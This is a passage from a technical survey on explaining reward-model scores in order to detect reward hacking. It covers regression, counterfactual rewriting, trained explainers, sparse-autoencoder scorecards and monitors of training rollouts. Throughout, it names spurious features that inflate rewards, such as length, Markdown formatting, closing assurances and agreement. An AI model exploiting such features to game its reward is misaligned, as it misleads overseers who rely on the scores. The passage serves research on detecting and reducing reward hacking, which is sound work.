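They compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, only one of which had been trained on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without that training and 2.09 in the model with it. In the trained model, a harmless reply therefore scored about 2 points higher than a harmful one with the same other labels, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without the training and 0.81 with it. Training on harmlessness data should raise the reward for harmlessness, so the higher harmlessness imprint in the trained model is some evidence that the method measures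 something real.

A high imprint does not guarantee that changing the feature will change the model's choices. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs. The trained reward model then matched the human choice 71% of the time, down from 74%. Only shifts in positive sentiment predicted the new disagreements, multiplying their odds by about 1.13. Shifts in eloquence had no significant effect, although 1,600 pairs may be too few to detect one. The labels are also a weak point, since some changed when a different language model assigned them.

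A regression can also use the responses that policies produce, which is the data a training monitor would have. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) fits one to the outputs of 11 policy models in three environments. It first predicts the reward from a judge's harmfulness score alone, then adds text features to measure how much more of the variation they explain. In the Therapy Talk environment, the harmfulness score barely predicted the reward. In two of the three environments, surface features explained a sizeable part of the variation that harmfulness did not, and asking the user questions raised the reward.

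### Why regression fits populations better than single scores

A regression coefficient averages a feature's effect over a set of responses, so every response with the same feature value gets the same credit. That credit can be badly wrong for a particular rollout. Suppose a list adds 2 points to a how-to guide but nothing to any other response, and only a few of the prompts ask for how-to guides. A regression on the whole set would give the list in a how-to guide almost no credit. An extra term for lists in how-to guides would fix this, but only someone who already suspected the problem would add it.

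The remainder also limits how well regression can explain a single score. Suppose the features explain 60% of the variance of a reward whose standard deviation is 2 points, which would be a good fit. The remainder then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect of most surface features. Over thousands of rollouts this variation mostly averages out, so regression can still track a trend, such as a growing reward for length.

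Regression also can't establish that a feature caused the score. Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete, and correlated features can distort each other's coefficients. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore considered simple correlations insufficient and used rewritten pairs instead.

### Editing one feature and scoring again

Counterfactual rewriting has four steps:

1. Choose a feature, such as an expression of confidence.
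2. Ask a language model to add or remove it and leave everything else alone.
3. Score the edited response with the same reward model.
4. Subtract one score from the other.

The target is the difference between the scores of two responses that are identical except for the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the average treatment effect of a feature on the reward as

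$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ is the response with the feature and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it. They also define separate averages for responses that already have the feature and for those that lack it, and these can differ substantially. Developers who want to know how much padding is earning should therefore strip it from padded rollouts, not add it to concise ones.

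In practice nobody has the perfect pair, because a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else they asked it to do. To see how much this matters, they put typos into movie reviews that begin with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o reworded it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores makes beginning with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points.

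RATE corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, but the typos stayed fixed, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite of $y$ without the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it, the estimates for a response that starts with the feature are

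$$\text{single rewrite:}\quad R(x,y) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

$$\text{double rewrite:}\quad R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

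Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. Typo correction plausibly meets both conditions. Length edits may violate the first, because a model that lengthens an answer may add facts and a model that shortens it may drop them. In that case, the double rewrite would count some of the value of the facts as an effect of length. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that the approach can work, not that it always will.

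On real reward models, comparing averages directly gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. That seems too strong in general, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite for their own pairs and still found reward models favoring longer answers that people disliked. But the gap between the two methods is a good reason to distrust a length effect based only on correlation.

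Rewriting costs more than regression. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice for one feature. At that rate, testing ten features on a group of 64 rollouts would cost about $1.50 per prompt, and a training run may use many thousands of prompts.

### A worked example

Consider an invented case. A user asks when chicken is safe to eat, and the policy gives two answers. Answer A reads: "Chicken is safe to eat at 74 °C (165 °F). Check the thickest part with a thermometer. You can rely on this completely." Answer B reads: "chicken is safe at 74 °C". A scores 1.2 points higher, and the question is how much of that comes from A's closing assurance. A language model edits each answer twice, with these results:

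| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| A, original | 3.0 |
| A, assurance removed | 2.6 |
| A, assurance put back | 2.9 |
| B, original | 1.8 |
| B, assurance added | 2.3 |
| B, assurance taken out again | 1.9 |

Removing the assurance from A lowers its score by 0.4 points, but the rewriter also dropped the Fahrenheit figure and never restored it. The two rewritten versions of A, which both lack the figure, are a fairer comparison, and they differ by 0.3. Adding the assurance to B raises its score by 0.5, but the rewriter also capitalized the first letter. The two rewritten versions of B differ by 0.4. The assurance therefore adds 0.3 or 0.4 points, a quarter to a third of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the thermometer tip, which is useful advice.

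Even this estimate needs a baseline. If harmless rewording also moves A's score by 0.3 points, the result could be noise. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that, in counterfactual prompting generally, the effect of changing a variable should exceed the effect of a benign change to the text. Different wordings of an assurance may also move the score by different amounts, so it helps to try several.

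Better instructions to the rewriter can reduce the unintended changes. The prompt in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has the rewriter identify what drives an attribute, improve only that, and then check the result. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead assume that some unintended changes will remain. When they train a network to recognize attributes such as length and confidence, they include a separate term for changes common to all the rewrites, so that the network doesn't learn these changes as part of the attributes.

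### Edits that reverse a preference

Some methods test whether an edit changes which of two responses the reward model scores higher. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in the two responses, then makes the higher-scored response worse or the lower-scored one better. If the preference flips, the edit is called a counterfactual, and the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the comparison. Otherwise the edit is called a semifactual, and the attribute counts as weakly relevant.

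The share of edits that flip the preference, measured over many comparisons, shows how sensitive the reward model is to those edits. One OpenAssistant model trained on harmlessness data often reversed its preference when an edit made the preferred answer more harmful, as it should. But on a question about betting on dog fights, making the preferred answer disrespectful raised that answer's score.

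The flip test is a crude way to attribute scores because its result depends on the size of the original gap. In the chicken example, neither edit reverses the order, so the assurance would count as weakly relevant even though it is worth up to a third of the gap. If the answers had started 0.1 points apart, the same edits would have flipped the preference. The search may also fail to find an edit that flips it. Jiang and colleagues found flips both by worsening the winner and by improving the loser in 69% to 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short replies, but in only 33% on a dataset of long ones.

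### Training a model to explain score differences

A fixed list of attributes can't include a feature that nobody thought of, and testing every attribute on every pair takes a lot of compute. *RewardExplainer* therefore trains a language model to read two responses and propose a free-text explanation of why one scored higher. Each explanation should name one specific behavior that a small edit could add or remove, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." The reward model stays fixed during this training.

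The researchers first fine-tuned explainers with 4 to 12 billion parameters on explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. The explainers then generated several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. To test each candidate, a rewriter added the behavior it described to the lower-scored response and removed that behavior from the higher-scored one. An explanation passed only if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

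The researchers matched explanations that passed the test with an equal number that failed, and trained the explainer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text. At this stage the explainer learns from the reward model's behavior and not just from GPT-4o's judgments of plausibility. The trained explainer can explain a new pair without any rewriting, but checking whether an explanation is right still requires running the test.

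Testing both additions and removals offers some protection against bad edits. If the rewriter also polishes the responses it edits, and so raises every score, additions will pass too easily, but removals will tend to fail. To keep the edits small, a language model first checks that the behavior is present in the higher-scored response and missing or weaker in the lower-scored one, and marks short phrases as evidence. The rewriter centers its edits on those phrases and is told not to fix mistakes. On a ten-point scale for minimal, well-targeted edits, GPT-5-mini rated these additions 9.6 and removals 9.3 on average. Without the marked phrases, the averages were 9.4 and 8.0. GPT-5-mini had also written the edits, but a second judge gave similar ratings.

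Even when ratings are high, an edit can change more than one thing. In one published example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation was that the better response answers directly before giving context. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused response, which raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit put a direct answer first, but it also gave a clear correction to a response that had suggested cattle might have wings, so some of the 2.7-point increase may be a reward for accuracy.

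The researchers tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The share that passed in both directions was as follows, with ranges covering the three explainers:

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
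| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

The feedback clearly helped. After DPO, about 38% to 48% of explanations passed, against 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. One explainer, retrained with three random seeds, still beat GPT-4o by about 6 percentage points on average. But most explanations failed, even though the test is lenient. It checks only the direction of each change, so a rise of 0.01 points counts as much as a rise of 3. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass. This baseline is rough, since some failures may come from edits the rewriter could not make.

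A second measure helps explain the failures. The researchers gave a judge one explanation and both responses, and asked which response should score higher based on that explanation alone. The judge picked the higher-scored response 82% to 92% of the time with explanations from the DPO-trained explainers, compared with 75% to 79% for GPT-4o's. Most explanations therefore describe a real difference between the responses and get its direction right, but fewer than half describe a difference that moves the score as predicted in both directions.

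The explanations may still be useful in bulk. To look for biases, the researchers kept the explanations that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with people. GPT-4o then wrote the biases this revealed into rejected responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for the Mistral model, and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of these gains. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with them and to 65.1% without them.

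### Reading a single judgment

Suppose a monitor flags a rollout whenever the explainer attributes its score to a spurious feature. If spurious features pass the two-way test about as often as the other explanations did, more than half of those flags will be based on an explanation that fails the test. Developers could run the test before acting on a flag, but this would require the rewriting that the trained explainer was meant to avoid. Pairing up 64 rollouts and checking three explanations per pair would take 192 rewrites for a single prompt.

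A failed test doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant, either. If a response has headings, bold text and bullet points, removing the headings may leave its score unchanged because the other formatting already earns the full bonus. The rewriter may also have damaged something else in the response. The failure rate is therefore not exactly the rate of false explanations, but a monitor that sees only the scores can't tell which failures have other causes.

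Passing doesn't show how much of the gap a feature explains, because the effects of separate edits can't be treated as shares of a score. In one published example, the user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The response that correctly said it has none scored 6.7 points higher than one that said it has four. All three explanations passed, but the three additions raised the lower score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, which sum to almost twice the gap. The three removals lowered the higher score by only 3.3 points in total. Perhaps each addition made it clear that a laptop has no legs, so the reward model gave most of the same reward for each.

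RATE's double rewrite doesn't solve this problem for a single rollout, because its errors cancel only on average. Outside methods are more reliable when they estimate how a feature affects rewards across many rollouts, with the two-way test reserved for a sample of the most important cases.

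## Attribution from the inside: splitting the score into internal features

Rewriting a response requires a call to a language model, and the edit may change more than it should. Developers who have the reward model's weights can instead leave the response unchanged and break down the computation that produced its score. Reward models suit this better than chatbots because their output is a single number. A chatbot's last layer turns its hidden state into probabilities for tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so anyone explaining its output must first choose which tokens to explain.

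### Why the score splits

Write $h$ for the reward model's final hidden state, $w$ for the weights of its last layer (the reward head) and $b$ for a constant. The score is

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

If $h$ is the sum of two vectors $u$ and $v$, then $w^\top h = w^\top u + w^\top v$, so any way of writing the state as a sum also splits the score into matching parts. The parts can be arbitrary, so a split that adds up correctly may still be meaningless.

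The architecture supplies one such sum. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. With $e$ for the initial embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the outputs of layer $\ell$'s two blocks,

$$r = w^\top e + \sum_{\ell} \big(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\big) + b$$

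A model with 32 layers has 64 block contributions. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the final state just before the reward head. In Llama models, this step divides the state by its overall size $s$ and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor, which can be folded into $w$. For any one response, $s$ is a single number, so dividing every contribution by it keeps the split exact. But $s$ depends on the whole state, so removing one block's output would also change the other contributions.

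Nadaf's library *reward-lens*, released in April 2026, computes this split for models with public weights. Nadaf ran it on ArmoRM, described below, and on a Skywork model older than the ones Fein and colleagues audited. In both, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs of responses. For one pair that tested helpfulness, it contributed 5.60 points on the Skywork model, and the two MLPs before it contributed 1.90 and 0.91. These figures don't show whether the points came from accuracy or from padding. To show that, the score has to be split into parts that correspond to properties of the response.

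### From blocks to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides parts that can often be interpreted. It has an encoder, which turns the hidden state into a long list of activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from them. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ that the decoder adds in proportion to the activation. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Training minimizes the difference between the original state and the rebuilt one. Writing $c$ for the decoder's constant and $\varepsilon$ for the remaining error, we have

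$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c + \varepsilon$$

and therefore

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top c + b + w^\top \varepsilon$$

A feature's contribution is its activation times $w^\top d_i$, its alignment with the reward head. The alignment is the same for every response and can be computed without running the model. A feature for cooking might be very active in every answer to a cooking question, but it contributes nothing if its direction is at right angles to $w$. *IR$^3$* calls the list of contributions a reward scorecard.

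In the invented chicken example, answer A scored 3.0 points and answer B scored 1.8. Suppose that an SAE finds three relevant features:

| Part of the score | Alignment | Activation in A | Activation in B | Points in A | Points in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical instructions | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Assurance | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Careless writing | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
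| Constants | | | | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Error | | | | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 |

The closing assurance accounts for 0.3 points, a quarter of the gap. The constants cancel when we compare the answers, as they would within a GRPO group. An eighth of the gap remains unexplained because the SAE didn't rebuild the states perfectly. An SAE can rebuild a state well overall and still have a large error along $w$, the one direction that affects the score. *IR$^3$* therefore adds a second term to the SAE's training loss to penalize that error.

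As of April 2026 Nadaf had built this tool but had not yet run it on a reward model. The planned experiment would measure how many features it takes to account for most of the variation in reward. If a few dozen are enough, people could check them all by hand.

### Concept directions

Developers who already know which property they want to track can look for a single direction instead of using an SAE. *reward-lens* finds a direction $v$ for each concept, much as Fein and colleagues built their difference-of-means probe for length. It then adds multiples of $v$ to the hidden state of other responses and records how the score changes.

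On the Skywork model, each unit of movement along the agreement direction raised the score by 1.002 points. The slopes for the other five concepts were 0.911 for verbosity, 0.847 for helpfulness, 0.825 for formality, 0.766 for confidence and 0.711 for hedging. The number of points a response gains by agreeing depends on how far it moves along the direction as well as the slope. For comparison, the preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness pairs were 6.4 points apart on average.

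Nadaf found that the score rose in nearly straight lines and considers this a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a meaningless direction would give an almost straight line. By default, the library adds the direction at the last layer, where the reward head is linear, so adding $\alpha v$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w^\top v$, apart from the effect of the rescaling step. If this explains the lines, each slope should be about the length of $w$ times the cosine of the angle between the concept and the reward head. The published numbers fit, since the slope is between 2.8 and 3 times that cosine for all six concepts.

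The names of the directions may also be misleading. Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, but both directions raised the score. Perhaps the positive examples for every concept had something else in common that the model rewards, such as being more complete. The agreement result is also puzzling, because the same model scored flattering agreement with a false claim much lower than an honest correction, although Nadaf tested only two such pairs. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalizes flattery. If so, a monitor that tracked the agreement direction would raise false alarms whenever the policy agreed with users who were right.

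### Features in the middle of the model

The scorecard formula applies to the last hidden state, but SAEs often work poorly there. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's hh dataset, which *SEAL* also used. The SAEs for later layers reconstructed the hidden states less accurately, and their features were harder to interpret.

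Alignment with $w$ alone isn't enough to score a feature from a middle layer, because later layers also use the feature to compute other things. Riggs and Brinkmann therefore removed features and reran the rest of the model. Testing all 32,000 this way would have been slow, so they first used gradients to estimate every feature's effect on the score, then removed the 300 most promising features individually.

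Several of these features had little to do with quality. One was active on "I don't know," and removing that feature raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02. Others penalized web addresses, including ones that a good answer might need. A commenter on the post counted these strings in the training data and found web addresses only in the rejected reply in 940 pairs and only in the preferred reply in 199. For "I don't know," the counts were 230 and 165, another case of a mild regularity in the data becoming a clear penalty.

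Riggs and Brinkmann also raised the scores of correct answers by adding text with no useful content. For example, they followed "France's capital is Paris" with a thank-you and the reply "No problem!" Removing the four features responsible lowered the score, but for most wordings it stayed above that of the plain answer. Similarly, when they added "You're right" and an apology for being wrong, removing three features reversed only part of the increase.

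One reason may be that an SAE often spreads a single concept over several features. For example, the penalty for repeated text came partly from a feature for the repetition and partly from another for the punctuation after it. In one test, removing both features closed most, but not all, of the gap between repetitive and normal answers. A scorecard that counted only one feature for repetition would therefore understate its effect, so developers would have to group related features before adding up their contributions.

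### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid both the reconstruction error and the later layers by changing the reward model itself. They call their design SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each sentence in a billion tokens of ordinary text. They then discard every layer above it and attach a reward head directly to the SAE's activations $z_i$:

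$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Every score is therefore an exact sum of at most 192 terms. During reward training, Zhang and colleagues keep the SAE encoder fixed but update the layers below it. This can change which texts activate a feature, so they name the features after training.

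The design did not reduce the larger model's accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for the older Skywork model, which has nearly twice as many parameters. With a randomly initialized encoder of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%, so the learned features evidently helped. SARMs built from a smaller Llama model scored only 62.5% and 64.2%.

Because each feature has its own weight, developers can edit the reward model by changing one number. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. The edit can't affect a response in which the feature is inactive, so the result mainly shows that this feature is active where it should be. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether SARM also isolates length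 or flattery.

### Separate scores by design

Developers can also decide on the parts before training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length, that read the same hidden state. The sum of their outputs, $r^Q + r^L$, had to predict people's preferences. An extra loss term kept the two apart:

$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

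Here $L$ is the response's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Minimizing this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's toward one. Another term pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be orthogonal. Chen and colleagues then discarded the length head and trained the policy on the quality score.

The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out preferences dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, both GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on an ordinary reward model. But some preference for longer answers remained. When people had chosen the longer answer, the quality score was higher for that answer 82.4% of the time. When they had chosen the shorter one, it was higher for that answer only 45.4% of the time, up from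 39.3% for the ordinary model. This may be because each batch mixes responses to many prompts, so the overall correlation can be zero even if the model still tends to give the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

ArmoRM, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, has 19 scores instead of two. The developers took an existing Llama-3 reward model, froze everything below the head, and fitted a linear layer to ratings on separate objectives. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) gives honesty, verbosity and safety as examples. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much each objective should count. Leaving aside a correction for bias between the objectives, the final score is

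$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

where the weights $g_k(x)$ sum to one. All rollouts for one prompt share the same weights, so the gap between any two of them splits neatly by objective. Across prompts the weights change, and Nadaf warns that no single direction represents the reward in this model. *reward-lens* uses the average of the 19 directions as an approximation, which may be one reason why none of its six concepts lined up well with ArmoRM's reward.

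Zhang and colleagues object that each objective is still a black box, and that collecting ratings for all of them is expensive. The first objection matters most for detecting hacking. If raters tended to rate longer answers as more helpful, padding would raise the helpfulness score and would appear in the breakdown as an improvement in helpfulness. An SAE's features start without such labels, but someone has to name them.

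### How features get their names

Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting passages that strongly activate it and asking a language model what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for SARM. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, with no clear deviations. The paper gives three example passages for this feature. One warns against asking for sensitive information, another suggests discussing equality, and the third is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If that closing line raises the score through this feature, a policy could learn to add it to every answer, and the scorecard would list the gain under ethics.

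A feature's name can also fail to distinguish doing something from mentioning it. In the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues label one feature "Profanity", but its examples include a sentence about deciding to stop swearing.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested their names more thoroughly. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets and trained an SAE on states three-quarters of the way through each model. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activations over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

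$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where the constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept the 32 that it rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched people's exactly more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. This agreement concerns relevance to safety, which is easier to judge than whether a detailed description is right.

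To check that the 32 features mattered, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs with the strongest safety signal, reversed the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. The smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy almost unchanged. When they dropped the 4% of pairs with the weakest safety signal, safety accuracy rose to 94.2%. The features therefore carry information about safety in the data, but $s_i$ measures association with people's choices, not points contributed to a score.

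SAFER uses GPT-4o's ratings to filter out patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. A monitor for reward hacking could use the same procedure but keep those patterns, because they are good candidates for spurious features.

Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a plausible feature name can be wrong. They divided reasoning produced during GRPO training into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained an SAE on both. Some of its features separated the groups cleanly. These features mostly tracked whether the solution was finished, though "reasoning quality" would have been a natural name for them. Among high-reward solutions, 99% ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69% of low-reward solutions. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning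 section had ended, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. An SAE trained without the reward had no features that separated the groups.

Researchers can avoid these mistakes more easily if they choose the property first and build matched pairs around it. They can then use the automatic description as a check, or correct it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find a feature that a language model had described as text highlighting key attributes of items. The passages that activated it had little in common except the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

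### Suppressing features to reduce a bias

If a feature causes a bias, suppressing it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this for formatting on six reward models based on Llama. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each SAE feature, they rescaled the average difference in activation between the two versions and its variance, then divided the first by the second. This favors features that respond to formatting strongly and consistently. They then set the top ten features to zero while the reward model scored a response, and passed the rebuilt states to the later layers.

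The experiment used existing SAEs, which researchers had released for every layer of the original Llama model. These SAEs worked tolerably on the reward models up to layer 9 and then deteriorated sharply. Even in the early layers, rebuilding the states without suppressing any features changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, so the early layers were enough for this bias. More abstract properties such as flattery may depend on deeper layers, where these SAEs fail.

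The test used RM-Bench, which asks a reward model to rank a correct response above an incorrect one. In the Hard comparisons the incorrect response has the better formatting, in the Easy ones the correct response does, and in the Normal ones both have the same formatting. The average accuracy of the six models was as follows:

| Comparisons | Before | After suppression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
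| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |

A model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on all three kinds of comparison. The drop on Easy comparisons is therefore partly a sign of success, since the models could no longer rely on formatting to find the right answer. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so the ten features accounted for less than a third of the bias. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style.

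Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain states, without an SAE. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective correction requires an SAE. That conclusion is too strong, because their alternative subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting. When Fein and colleagues removed only the part of each state along the length direction, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

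*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward head instead of the hidden states. It starts from pairs in which the reward model preferred a hacked response to a good one, and averages the difference between their final states to get a hacking direction $v$ of length one. Removing $v$ from the head has the same effect as removing it from every final state, because

$$\big(w - (w^\top v)\,v\big)^\top h = w^\top\big(h - (v^\top h)\,v\big)$$

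The edit adds nothing to the cost of scoring, but it needs examples of the hack.

Features found in one reward model may affect scores differently in another. When Sun and colleagues suppressed the Skywork model's formatting features in five related models, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose in all five. But in one of them, Tulu, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy comparisons and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall. Tulu apparently also used these features to assess other qualities, such as clarity. A monitor can reuse a related model's list of features, but it needs to remeasure each feature's effect on the score.

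In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for suspicious features without choosing a property in advance. They use SAEs to find features behind preferences that reverse when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. Such a feature could be worth investigating even before anyone has named it.

### Access and cost

All of these methods require the reward model's weights, or at least its hidden states. *What's In My Human Feedback?* offers a partial substitute for outsiders who have only the preference data. It applies SAEs to that data and finds a small number of interpretable features in what annotators preferred. A reward model trained on the data may still have other preferences, such as ones inherited from its base model.

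For those with access, the main computation is the initial training of the SAE, which Nadaf estimates takes 8 to 24 hours on a single high-end GPU for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. After that, the scorecard needs only a small encoder and the hidden state that the reward model already computes, so developers could produce one for every rollout with far less compute than rewriting takes. But Nadaf found that large contributions don't reliably indicate what the score depends on, so developers would still need to check the scorecard against interventions.

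## How far an attribution can be trusted

The contributions attributed to a response's features may add up exactly to its score and still be a poor guide to which features caused the score, meaning those whose removal would change it. Monitoring for reward hacking depends on identifying these causes, because a policy learns from how its score would change if it wrote something else.

### Contribution and cause

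Nadaf compared the two in the Skywork model and ArmoRM. For one pair of responses at a time, *reward-lens* computed how many points each of the 64 attention and MLP blocks contributed. It then replaced one block's output on the preferred response with the same block's output on the rejected response, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how far the score moved. It did this for every block, so Nadaf could rank the blocks by contribution and by effect. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

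| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most, but swapping their outputs had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP's output had the largest effect, 30.31 points.

Nadaf explains this by redundancy in the network. Suppose a late block adds 2 points for a list, and a block after it adds 1.5 points for the same list only when the first block's signal is missing. The first block contributes 2 points, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Early blocks can show the opposite pattern. A block that identifies words may contribute zero because it writes nothing that the reward head reads, even though later blocks depend on its output.

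McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs that had been suppressing the answer also suppressed it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation as the change in the model's output minus the change in the block's own contribution. In the list example, this is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 points. Across ordinary text, the repair of single attention heads was incomplete and noisy, so developers can't convert contributions into effects by applying a fixed correction.

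But redundancy doesn't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the rescaling step and the reward head come after it, so no later block can compensate. Swapping its output should move the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Those contributions may have been similar. Another possible reason is that *reward-lens* swaps activations only at the positions that both responses have, while the reward head reads the last token. If the preferred response was longer, the swap missed its last token, and only attention blocks in later layers could carry the change there. The first MLP has 31 layers after it and the last has none, so this could produce much the same pattern without redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found that contributions and effects correlated poorly except in the late layers, which is where Nadaf's results disagree most clearly.

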